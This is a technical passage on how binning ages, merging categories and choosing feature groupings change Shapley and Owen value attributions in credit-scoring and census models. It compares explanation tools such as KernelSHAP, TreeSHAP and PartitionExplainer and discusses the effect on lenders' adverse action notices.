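With the boundary at 45, the attribution for a 20-year-old changes from −2 to −1, and the attribution for a 40-year-old changes from 0 to −1. With the boundary at 35, the 40-year-old's attribution is 1. The choice of bins can therefore determine whether the attribution for the same person's age is negative, positive or zero.

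Each binned attribution in the table is the average of the exact attributions in that bin, because the model is linear and each bin is coded by its average. Merging bins therefore can't increase the average size of the age attributions, since positive and negative values within a bin partly cancel. If all ages shared one bin, every attribution to age would be zero, even though the original score depends on age.

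Age is a single player in all three versions. In this model, the Shapley and Owen values are the same for any grouping.

### Lost information and added players

The earlier example with prior default and age band shows both effects. Suppose band b contains only people aged 30 and 40, in equal numbers, and prior default is independent of exact age. Among applicants with a prior default, a model that uses exact ages gives a score of 16 to a 30-year-old and 8 to a 40-year-old. Everyone else gets 0. A model that uses the bands gives both applicants the average, 12.

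| Version of age | Applicant | Default | Age, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age | 30, prior default | 5 | 9 |
| Exact age | 40, prior default | 3 | 3 |
| Age band as one feature | Either | 4 | 6 |
| Indicator columns for b and c, summed Shapley values | Either | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| Indicator columns for b and c, Owen values with the columns grouped | Either | 4 | 6 |

(The two rows for indicator columns use tree 1.)

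Binning changes the attribution to age from 9 to 6 for the 30-year-old and from 3 to 6 for the 40-year-old. As before, splitting the band into columns raises the total to 6.33, and the Owen value brings it back to 6. No grouping of the columns can recover the 9 and the 3, because the two applicants have identical rows after binning.

The attribution to default also changes, although that column stays the same. Default and age interact, so when binning changes the score they produce together, it changes both attributions.

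Whether 6 is the right attribution depends on where the binning happens. If the lender's model receives only the age band, the difference between 30 and 40 doesn't affect the score, so both applicants score 12 and 6 is correct. If the model uses exact ages and the analyst bins them only for the explanation, the attributions explain the wrong score. The base value of 2 and the attributions of 4 and 6 add up to 12, but the actual scores are 16 and 8. Comparing that sum with each applicant's actual score would reveal the problem.

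Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the same loss for a different measure, which is how much a feature changes an applicant's log-odds of default once the rest of the credit record is known. One of their estimators first sorts the feature's values into classes. The result matches the exact measure only if all values in a class are equally informative about default, given the rest of the record. Otherwise, it estimates an average over the class, so "coarsening changes the target", and collecting more data would not remove the difference.

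### A frozen model with binned ages

Patel measured the effect of lost information with the random forest for the Adult census data, which was frozen after it was trained on exact ages. In six test conditions, a binning step replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before the forest received it. The conditions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people in each condition. Age stayed in one column, so the number of players never changed.

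The attributions came from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. It used 1,500 samples, while the 12 features have 4,096 possible coalitions. Because the sampling is random, repeated runs give slightly different attributions for the same model and data. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times on the exact ages and used the differences between runs as a noise floor. The median difference in the age attribution was 0.00036, or 0.036 percentage points of the predicted probability of earning more than $50,000.

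| Bins | Median change in age attribution | Change divided by noise floor | Predicted class changed | Change beyond noise, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 3.3% | 85% |
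| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 45% |

The median change exceeded the noise floor in all six conditions. The last column counts people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose change in age attribution was larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. Such a change is detectable but may not matter in practice. With ten bins containing equal numbers of people, 45% of people meet this criterion, but the median change is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

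With three equal-width bins, everyone younger than about 41 received an age of 29.2, and the median change in attribution was about two percentage points. Three bins with equal numbers of people changed ages by the same average amount, 6.4 years, but the median change in attribution was less than a third as large. The effect therefore depends on how far binning moves people's ages, which ages move, and how much the model's output varies between the old and new values.

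Standard checks of the model would have missed most of this. The AUROC on the test data never fell below 0.9097, compared with 0.9138 for exact ages. The median change in a person's predicted probability was at most 0.0052. People with larger changes in their predictions tended to have larger changes in their age attributions, but the rank correlation was only 0.42 to 0.76.

Binning hardly changed the ranking of the features. Patel ranked the 12 features by the size of their attributions and compared the order before and after binning. In every condition, the median rank correlation was at least 0.979, where 1 means an identical order, and the median overlap among the top three features was complete. Age's rank was less stable with three equal-width bins, where it moved by at least one place for 80% of people and the median shift was 1.5 places. In the other five conditions, its median shift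 was zero.

A reader who wants only the top three features would therefore usually notice no difference. The sizes of the attributions are less reliable. With three equal-width bins, age's share of the combined size of all attributions typically changed by about 5 percentage points, which Patel considers enough to reorder features in the middle of the list.

### The same model at a different input

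Patel also shows exactly what KernelSHAP explains in this design. Write f for the forest, q for the binning step, x for the person and B for the background data. Then

KernelSHAP(f ∘ q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

On the left, KernelSHAP explains the binning step and the forest together, using exact ages. On the right, it explains the forest alone, using binned ages for the person and everyone in the background data.

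The two sides are equal because KernelSHAP builds each artificial row by taking each feature from either the person or a background row. The analyst can bin age before or after this step and get the same row. Patel checked the equality on 12 people in two conditions and found no difference.

In the linear example, −1 is the correct attribution for someone aged 30 when the other people are aged 30 or 55. After binning, a 20-year-old also gets −1 because the model now receives 30 as their age, so the change is not a KernelSHAP error. Patel concludes that an experiment with a frozen model cannot separate the effect of a new representation from the effect of changing the model's input.

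The two sides also have the same Owen values for every partition, because they have the same worth for every coalition. Grouping age with another feature could change how the total is divided between those features, but the worths would still be computed from binned ages.

Patel compared KernelSHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar inputs. The change in LIME's age coefficient exceeded LIME's own noise floor in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. This does not make LIME more reliable, because its noise floor was about six times as high as KernelSHAP's and variation between runs could hide a real effect. Shapley values must also add up to the prediction minus the average, so a change in that difference has to appear in some feature's attribution, but it does not have to appear in LIME's coefficients. Patel could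 not determine how much each of these reasons contributed to the result.

The number used to represent each bin also mattered. When Patel used the median age in each of five equal-width bins instead of the midpoint, the typical change in age's share of the attributions rose from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points. All these results were computed with the marginal game for one feature, one dataset and one forest, so other models could be more or less sensitive.

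### Models retrained on binned ages

In a smaller experiment with 60 people, Patel trained a second forest on binned ages. The typical change in age's share was 2.0 percentage points, about twice the change for the frozen forest with five bins with equal numbers of people. Retraining adds another source of change because the new model may use age differently.

In the main sensitivity tests of *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) retrained their model for each new version of a feature. For age, they used survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia, with eight features, five of them categorical. They trained an ensemble of boosted trees to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000.

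As the number of age bins increased, the average attribution to age grew, and age became the most important feature for more people. This fits the linear example, where finer bins preserve more of the differences between people. When age had been the most important feature before binning, it often fell by three to five places. In some cases, its rank changed by as many as 20 places. The shifts also varied among age groups and were greatest in the third bin, so the same binning scheme can affect some people's explanations much more than others'.

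Some of the change may reflect a real difference between the models. In *Encoding Matters*, Kopp, Maudet and colleagues tested how a categorical variable's encoding affects a model's reliance on it. They measured reliance by shuffling the variable's values and recording how much the predictions changed. In small neural networks, reliance depended on the encoding in all five real datasets and in the synthetic ones, and indicator columns generally produced the most reliance. They used only 50 training examples per class to make such differences easier to see, so the effect may be smaller in models trained on more data.

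If a retrained model relies less on age, a smaller attribution to age is correct. The difference between the two attributions doesn't by itself show that the explanation method failed. It still matters to a lender, because the main reason the lender gives an applicant can depend on which of two similarly accurate models it uses.

### Twenty places or almost none

The shift of up to 20 places does not necessarily contradict Patel's stable rankings. A feature in a list of eight can move by at most seven places, so the ranking must have included indicator columns as separate entries. Hwang and colleagues do not state that it did, but they encoded all five categorical features as indicator columns, so their models had many more columns than features.

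Ranking columns instead of whole features can greatly exaggerate how much binning changes a feature's rank. Suppose binning reduces the attribution to age from 0.5 to 0.1. Occupation fills ten columns with an attribution of 0.15 each, and the model is additive, so occupation's total is 1.5. Age falls from first to eleventh among the columns, but when the two features are ranked by their totals, age is second both before and after binning.

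Patel avoided this problem by ranking 12 whole features. The 20-place shift is also an extreme from a large dataset, while Patel's rank correlations are medians over 120 people. Hwang and colleagues retrained boosted trees, whereas Patel's main results come from a frozen random forest. The results are therefore compatible, but they do not show how much of the larger shift comes from counting columns and how much from retraining or lost information.

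Typical results can also hide larger changes for individuals. Hwang and colleagues kept a model fixed and divided age into 12 equal-width bins, and for one person age fell from first to fifth place. They chose this person to illustrate the problem, so the example is not evidence of how often such falls happen.

An analyst could answer part of the question by grouping the columns of each categorical feature and ranking features by their Owen totals. Age would then be ranked against occupation as a whole, and any remaining shift would have to come from the binned ages or the retrained model.

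### Merged categories

Merging categories discards information in the same way. Suppose region has four equally common levels that add 4, 0, 2 and 2 points to a score. Their attributions are 2, −2, 0 and 0. If the analyst merges the first two levels and gives both their average of 2 points, region receives an attribution of 0 for everyone, even though the original model scores those two levels 4 points apart.

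Merging categories tends to distort the attributions of small categories the most. If 90% of a merged category would have received an attribution of 1 and the other 10% an attribution of −4, everyone in it receives the weighted average of 0.5. The attribution changes sign for the smaller group but remains similar for the larger one.

*Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of models that predict students' success in college, reports that such mergers are common in research on fairness. To examine the limits of this practice, it merged White with Asian students, and Black with Hispanic and multiracial students, but also compared each group with all the others. Comparing two merged categories can conceal the distinct experiences and outcomes that research has found among students of different racial and ethnic groups.

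Hwang and colleagues tested how merging race categories affects SHAP values. Their baseline had four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. In one set of experiments, they kept a single category, merged the rest and retrained the model. The average attribution to race fell in every case.

The average could be misleading, though. Merging every race except White into one category lowered race's average attribution only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Merging every race except Asian lowered both numbers substantially. But among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average attribution was higher than in the baseline. A merger can therefore make race look less important overall while increasing its attribution for some people.

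Hwang and colleagues calculated a total for race by adding the SHAP values of its indicator columns. This sum can differ from the value race would have as a single feature. Merging categories also changes the number of columns, from four to two in these experiments, so the error in the sum may change too. The reported decline may therefore combine the effects of lost information, a different set of players and a retrained model. Using Owen values with the race columns grouped would remove only the effect of the extra players.

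Retraining cannot explain the largest decline. In a separate experiment on public health insurance, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, and merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. They suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that the merger diluted it. Because the model had not changed, the low attribution was not evidence that it had stopped using race. Someone could deliberately choose bins or merged categories that make a protected feature look unimportant. An auditor who receives only the merged data cannot recover the original categories by grouping columns, so they need the data from before the merger.

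## How the choice of groups changes the explanation

An analyst who computes Owen values has to decide how to group the columns. Different groupings can give the same column very different attributions, even when the model, the applicant and the reference row stay the same.

### One score, several divisions

Suppose a lender's model uses three 0/1 columns. Column A records a missed payment declared on the application form, column B a missed payment in the credit bureau's file, and column C a low income, also from the form. The risk score is 12 if C is 1 and at least one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. The applicant has a 1 in every column, and the reference row has all 0s. The worth v of a coalition is therefore 12 if it contains C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. Wiese's example of an employer with two interchangeable workers gives the same game, with C as the employer.

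| Partition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every column separate (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| {A,B} and {C} | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| {A,C} and {B} | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| {B,C} and {A} | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All three in one group | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Column B adds 12 only if it joins after C and before A. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 12/6 = 2. The same order is one of the four that keep A and B together, so grouping those two columns raises B's attribution to 12/4 = 3. If the analyst groups A and C instead, B can never join between them, and its attribution is 0. Columns A and B have identical roles in the model, so the difference between 3 and 0 comes entirely from the partition.

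The choice of groups can also change which factor ranks first. Suppose column A adds 1 more point by itself, for a total score of 13. With separate columns, A receives 3, B receives 2 and income (column C) receives 8, more than the two payment columns' combined 5. If the analyst groups A and B as payment history, that group receives 7 and income receives 6.

In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to attribution rules from game theory, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn that group scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because each partition creates a new game between the groups. An increase in B's attribution from 2 to 3 therefore does not mean that the model relies more on B. The analyst needs a reason for choosing one partition. In this example, A and B could be grouped because they describe the same kind of event and probably correlate, A and C because they come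 from the same form, or all three because they interact in the model.

### Columns that belong together in the data

Grouping columns because they encode the same original feature requires less judgement from the analyst than any other reason for grouping. It assumes that the reader wants the original feature explained. Anyone with the original table can check the groups, and each group's total matches the attribution its original feature gets when the same model is explained with the original features as players.

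Grouping columns by their original field misleads when the choice of fields is somewhat arbitrary. One lender may ask for sex and marital status in a single question, with answers such as "single woman", while another asks two questions. The same facts would form one group for the first lender and two for the second. Grouping by field also separates columns A and B, because they come from different fields, even though they may record the same missed payment.

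Sudjianto and Burakov group fields that are linked by arithmetic, such as card balance, credit limit and utilization, which is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have. The analyst therefore has almost as little choice about this group as about a group of indicator columns, which the encoding determines.

### Shared meaning and the group axioms

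Often the reason for grouping is only that several features describe the same thing, such as payments overdue by 30, 60 and 90 days. Chen, Chen and Ye support this practice with four requirements, or group axioms, for a group's total attribution:

- The total stays the same if the analyst records the group's information in another, linearly equivalent form.
- It also stays the same if a ratio replaces one of the amounts.
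- If a higher value in one of the group's columns never lowers the model's output, raising that value does not lower the group's total.
- If one column is always more serious than another, moving units from the less serious column to the more serious one does not lower the total.

They prove that the group Shapley value, and therefore the sum of a group's Owen values, meets all four. The sum of ordinary Shapley values can fail each of them, as their examples show:

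| Change to the table or the person | Summed Shapley values | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Count all overdue payments instead of only the short ones | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| Replace retained earnings with their ratio to total assets | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Raise one count of missed payments from 2 to 4 | 4/3 → 7/6 | 1 → 1 |
| Turn three shorter overdue payments into longer ones | 1.25 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

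(All values are approximate. The ratio example uses a reference row of zeros, so it has to treat 0/0 as 0.)

The third row looks the strangest, since a person with more missed payments gets a smaller total for missed payments. The model is σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where the first two columns count missed payments and the third, which can be thought of as savings, lowers the risk. For a person with the values 2, 2 and 2, savings can offset either kind of missed payment alone, but not both, so the Shapley value of savings is −1/3. The output is close to 1 for this person and close to 0 for the reference row, which leaves 4/3 for the payments. If the first count rises to 4, savings can no longer offset it. The Shapley value of savings then changes from −1/3 to −1/6, and the payment total falls to 7/6.

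Chen, Chen and Ye call this result absurd. It is hard to defend as a description of payment history, although each column's Shapley value is correct for its own game. The group Shapley value avoids the problem because it never separates the two counts.

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference row to the person's row. It meets only the first of the four requirements.

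The axioms are a good reason to use group totals once the groups are chosen, but they don't determine which features belong together. Even a single group containing every feature satisfies all four, since its total is the prediction minus the reference output. Chen, Chen and Ye therefore recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit, and grouping a ratio with the amount used to calculate it.

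They apply this advice to a public credit dataset with ten features. Three counts of late payments form one group, the debt ratio and monthly income form another, and the numbers of open credit lines and mortgages form a third. Card utilization, dependents and age stay separate. Another analyst could reasonably put dependents with income, because both affect how much a household can repay. Whether features share a meaning is a matter of judgement, and a label such as "personal circumstances" can cover features that have little in common.

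One borrower in the dataset had nine late payments and card balances slightly above the credit limit. Card utilization had the largest attribution of any single column, but late payments had the largest total of any group. Chen, Chen and Ye then changed one payment from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. Although this made the borrower's record worse, the sum of the three Shapley values for late payments fell, while the sum of the Owen values did not.

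### Correlated features

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) recommends grouping strongly correlated features to avoid unrealistic artificial rows. The method assumes that the features correlate because they measure one underlying quantity. In the paper's simulated credit data, for example, three columns measure missed payments and two measure recent credit inquiries.

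Features can also correlate for other reasons. For example, people in some neighbourhoods may have lower incomes. If an analyst groups neighbourhood with income, the explanation gives one combined value for both. A reader cannot tell whether the model penalizes the neighbourhood itself, which an auditor may want to know.

Correlations also depend on the population and may change from one year's applicants to the next. The analyst has to choose a cut-off for grouping features, and there may be no obvious choice when moderate correlations form a chain. If A correlates with B and B with C, a rule that joins every correlated pair puts all three in one group, even if A and C are nearly unrelated. The proven gain in stability requires the groups to be independent of each other, and correlation within a group does not guarantee that.

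### Features that interact in the model

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) derives the groups from the game. Two sets of features interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The method looks for the smallest groups that do not interact with each other, so that the prediction is a base value plus one amount per group. Each group's attribution is the change in output that the group produces alone.

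One of Sivill and Flach's examples is the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero, and a person for whom each feature equals 1. Each feature's Shapley value is 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and a single value of 2 to x₂ and x₃ as a group. They prefer this because setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero would lower the output by 2, twice as much as setting x₁ to zero.

In the conditional game, Shapley Sets also joins features that are related in the data. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₃, and the data include an unused feature x₂ that is an exact copy of x₃. All features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, x₁ is independent of the other two, and the person has a 1 in each. The Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and 1/4 each for x₂ and x₃. (Sivill and Flach state that each copy receives more than x₁, which is incorrect when the features have the same average.) If the analyst drops x₂, x₃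 receives 1/2. Shapley Sets gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/2 to the pair, so the pair's total is the same as what x₃ receives when x₂ is dropped.

When columns are grouped by interaction, no dividend involves more than one group, so each column's Owen value equals its Shapley value. The partition changes only how many bars the reader sees.

The method is less useful when most features interact, as they may in a neural network or a large collection of deep trees. All the features can then end up in one group, whose bar shows only the prediction minus the base value. This happens in the missed-payment model, where A and B each interact with C. The grouping also depends on the scale of the output. In a logistic regression without interactions, each column is its own group if the output is in log-odds, but all the columns that affect the output belong to one group if it is a probability.

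Finding the groups can also go wrong. The algorithm tests one set of features against another by checking whether

| v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T) | > ε

where v is the change from the base value and ε is a small threshold. If the test finds an interaction, the algorithm splits the second set in half and repeats the test, which takes roughly n log n steps for n features. But effects within a set can cancel. For the applicant in the missed-payment example, testing A against {B,C} gives 12 − 0 − 12 = 0, so the algorithm would find no interaction and give A nothing. Other pairs of rows would reveal the interaction, but the published procedure draws only one random pair for each test.

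### Groups inside groups

An analyst can also nest groups, for example by placing card payments and rent payments inside payment history, and payment history inside credit record. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, propose a condition for such hierarchies called the positive T-property. Under this condition, if the model assigns a small group to a category, it must also assign every larger group containing it to that category. They developed the condition for images, where a model that labels a segment showing a dog's face "dog" should also label every larger segment containing it "dog".

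Their method for images starts with segments bounded by visible edges and merges neighbours that have similar scores when each is given to the model alone. The proof that this satisfies the condition assumes that a merged segment's score is close to the average of its parts' scores. Interactions can break that assumption. For example, if a model outputs 12 when exactly one of two columns is 1, each column alone scores 12, so the method would merge them even though they score 0 together.

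For tabular data, the condition may rule out very few groups. In the missed-payment example, no single column raises the score, so both {A,B} and {A,C} satisfy it. A reasonable group can also violate the condition. For example, a recent missed payment may signal high risk on its own but not alongside a long record of repayment, and a lender may still want both in a group called payment history.

Zhou and colleagues include one test on a table, the Adult census data. They graphed the correlations between features and the correlations between attributions, and the two graphs matched more closely for O-Shap than for SHAP. They do not give a score for the match or explain how they grouped the features, although a table has no visible edges to start from. The comparison is also a weak test of accuracy. If a model ignores one of two correlated features, that feature's correct attribution in the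 marginal game is zero for every person in the data, so the attributions should not reproduce the correlation.

### What the reader sees

Grouping can change the attributions in an explanation and replace several bars with one. Naudot and colleagues illustrate both effects with a small fraud classifier trained on synthetic data. It uses signals such as the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location. To explain predictions of account takeover, they group the last three signals because all three describe a suspicious login.

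Naudot and colleagues compare three charts. The first shows Shapley values for the separate signals, and the second shows their Owen values. In the third, a single bar for the login replaces the three separate bars and shows the sum of their Owen values. They recommend the first chart for studying individual signals, the second when several signals form one channel of evidence, and the third when only the channel's total matters. They discuss the charts without giving the numbers, so the example illustrates the choice but does not show how large the effect is.

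Nair and colleagues do give numbers. They trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features and explained why two applicants were riskier than a reference applicant who would be accepted. The second applicant had an 86% predicted probability of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The difference was about 5.91 in log-odds:

| Group | Columns as separate players | Their sum | Group as one player |
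|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.850, 1.712, 0.984 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.565 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balance | 0.028, −0.201 | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilization | −0.001, −0.024 | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With separate columns, the largest bar accounts for 31% of the difference. With groups, missed payments account for 76%. Most of this change comes from combining the three missed-payment bars, which already added up to 77%. But grouping also raises credit age's attribution from 1.565 to 1.785, even though credit age is a single column both times.

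The balance group shows how a total can hide opposite signs. Average card balance slightly raised this applicant's risk and total balance lowered it, but the reader sees only one negative bar. The amounts are small here, but if one feature adds 4 points and another subtracts 4, the group total can be zero, and a reader could think the model ignores the group. Showing each feature's Owen value below the total would prevent that mistake, though the split between features may be unreliable if they are strongly dependent.

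### Reasons for declining credit

These differences become a practical problem when a lender has to explain why it declined an applicant. In the United States, the lender does this in an adverse action notice, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes as including a list of "principal reasons" for the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the notice. According to Sudjianto and Burakov's October 2026 summary of the regulation, a lender must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

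Regulation B and its official interpretations also describe ways to select the reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Nair and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the rules required only that explanations be clear and well supported. None of these three papers mentions a rule for grouping a model's columns.

Suppose a lender's notice lists the two factors with the largest positive attributions. For the second applicant in Nair and colleagues' example, ranking the columns would give the number of accounts at least 30 days past due and the total amount past due. Ranking the groups would give missed payments and credit age. The column ranking leaves out credit age, which accounts for more than a quarter of the difference, because both places go to columns about missed payments. For the first applicant, both rankings give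 credit age and recent inquiries.

Grouping creates the opposite problem if the label becomes too vague. An applicant who reads "missed payments" can't tell whether the number of late accounts or the amount owed mattered more. Sudjianto and Burakov make the same point about their group of card balance, limit and utilization, where a large total doesn't show whether the notice should list high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

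Owen values would divide the group's total among utilization, balance and credit limit, but only by evaluating records in which utilization no longer equals the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov instead look at the applicant's record. In one simulated case, the applicant had about the same credit limit as similar accepted applicants but twice their average balance, which suggests high utilization as the reason. A lender could therefore use group totals to rank the factors and the applicant's record to word each reason. The wording would then depend on a separate comparison, which the lender should also be able to justify.

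Shanklin and colleagues study a procedure proposed by a US bank, which compares notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley attribution of their reasons. They argue that such a procedure involves choices that its mathematics cannot justify, and that the purpose of the notice and the rules about its content support only some of them. The partition is one such choice, because it determines which candidate reasons are ranked for inclusion in the notice.

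### Are the explanations arbitrary?

Analysts who can choose the groups freely can choose them to get a convenient result. Ten columns can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. A lender that wanted to hide the role of the credit bureau's record could group A with C and report that column B contributed nothing. Another lender could group a questionable feature with one that has the opposite effect, so that their combined contribution is close to zero. Both explanations would be calculated correctly and would add up to the correct score.

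The usual alternative, treating every column as a separate player, does not avoid the problem, because it is also a partition. It leaves the choice to whoever designed the table. As in the earlier lending example, the Shapley values depend on the number of payment columns. With k redundant columns, income adds 12 unless it joins first, so

φ_income = 12k / (k + 1)

and the payment columns share the remaining 12/(k + 1). With nine such columns, the payments receive only 1.2 in total, compared with 6 if the analyst groups them. A lender could therefore make missed payments look almost irrelevant by recording them several times.

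This reply shows that there is no neutral default, but some partitions are still better than others. Indicator columns of one feature belong together for a reason that an outsider can check, unlike columns whose grouping happens to cancel an unwelcome attribution. Naudot and colleagues similarly advise treating features as one unit only if they form a real unit of meaning or operation, not just because it is technically possible.

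Choices other than the partition also affect the result. In a simulation with six fixed groups, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant with accepted ones. When they used the most similar accepted applicants instead of a random sample of those near the cut-off, the leading group changed for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, with the same comparison applicants, changed the leading group for only about 7%.

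A lender can limit its discretion by fixing the partition before it explains any decision, using the same one for every applicant, and recording why it formed each group. It can also test other defensible partitions. If the main reason for a decision stays the same, the choice of partition matters little for that applicant. If the reason changes, the lender should find out which interaction causes the disagreement. In the missed-payment example, the disagreement arises because the score requires both a low income and a missed payment. The lender could give that combination as the reason, which would be true under every partition.

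## What explanation software computes

Tools that report "SHAP values" for a categorical feature stored in indicator columns do not all compute the same quantity. The table compares their results for the running example's applicant with a score of 12. The model is tree 1, which splits on default, then on column c, then on column b. When the original features are the players, default receives 4 and age band receives 6.

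| Tool and setting | default | b | c | Age total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, separate columns | 3.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 6.33 |
| KernelSHAP, age columns grouped | 4 | | | 6 |
| shapr, separate columns | 4.17 | 5.17 | 0.67 | 5.83 |
| shapr, age columns grouped | 4 | | | 6 |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | 3.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 6.33 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | 3.83 | 3.83 | 2.33 | 6.17 |
| PartitionExplainer, b and c joined first | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
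| PartitionExplainer, default and b joined first | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

(The values assume that each tool uses the six background rows and evaluates every coalition it needs.)

### Columns or groups as players

KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted regression to the results. By default, it treats each input column as a player and estimates the columns' Shapley values in the marginal game. In Seldon's example for the Alibi library, the 12 features of the Adult census data become 49 columns, and the analyst can pass a list that groups the columns by feature. KernelSHAP then estimates one group Shapley value per feature but does not divide it among the feature's columns, so neither setting produces Owen values.

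Grouping also makes the estimate more reliable. By default, Alibi's KernelSHAP draws 2M + 2,048 samples, where M is the number of players. With 49 columns, it draws 2,146 samples from about 563 trillion coalitions, while with 12 groups it draws 2,072 from only 4,096. Because the number of samples hardly changes, grouping may save little time, according to Seldon's guide.

The list of groups can also affect the background data. If the analyst has Alibi summarize the background rows, it uses averaged cluster centres when the data have no groups or categorical variables. Otherwise it samples real rows at random, which avoids fractional indicator values.

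The R package shapr extends KernelSHAP to dependent features, according to its *general usage* guide. It therefore estimates the conditional game. When the players are groups, it computes the conditional group Shapley values that Jullum and colleagues proposed. These match Alibi's grouped values in the running example because default and age band are independent.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid listing coalitions. Both of its versions treat columns as players. The interventional version uses a set of background rows to compute the marginal game, so it gives each column the same value as an exact KernelSHAP calculation with those rows.

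The path-dependent version needs no background rows. At each split, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch if the column is in the coalition. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows at that split. To find the worth of c alone in tree 1, it gives the prior-default branch a weight of 1/2, follows the applicant's branch at c, and gives the b = 1 branch a weight of 1/2. The result is 12 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3, as in the conditional game (c is worth 2 in the marginal game). The worth of b alone is 4, as in the marginal game (b is worth 6 in the conditional game).

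These worths depend on the order of the splits, even between trees that give the same output for every input. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* constructs an example with two features. The output is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, the output is 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other on x₁ first. With the paper's data proportions, a person with negative x₁ and positive x₂ gets these attributions:

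| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal game, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The feature with the larger effect changes for 27% of the population. The first splits of the two trees separate the training data almost equally well, so a learning algorithm could plausibly produce either one.

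The 2023 paper describes the interventional version as the default in the SHAP library. Defaults can change between releases, so an analyst who wants to explain the marginal game should set `feature_perturbation` explicitly and supply background rows.

### How PartitionExplainer divides a prediction

PartitionExplainer, another tool in the SHAP library, works with any model. It takes a binary tree that groups the columns, with each column as a leaf, and applies the Owen division at every branch. This tree is separate from any decision tree in the model. The results, which the SHAP documentation calls Owen values, are Owen values for nested groups and can differ from those for a single flat partition.

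Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let T be the current branch, Q the columns outside T that are already known, and i the column of interest. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, and i is in T₁, then

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁)

If T cannot be split further, then

Ω_i(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|

The calculation starts with Q empty and T containing every column. At each branch, it gives equal weight to two cases, one where the other half is entirely known and one where it is entirely unknown.

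If tree 1's first split separates default from {b,c}, the recursion gives the ordinary Owen values, because the model has only two features and that split is the same as the flat partition.

With more than two features, a binary tree also has to group the features themselves. Suppose a score is 12 if four columns all have the applicant's values and 0 otherwise. Columns 1 and 2 encode one feature, and columns 3 and 4 are separate features.

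| Grouping | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat partition {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tree that joins 1 and 2, then adds 3, then 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Tree that joins 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The flat partition gives each of the three features its correct Shapley value of 4. Both trees keep columns 1 and 2, which encode one feature, on the same branch, but one tree gives that feature a value of 3 and the other gives it 6. So keeping a feature's columns on one branch is not enough to recover its Shapley value.

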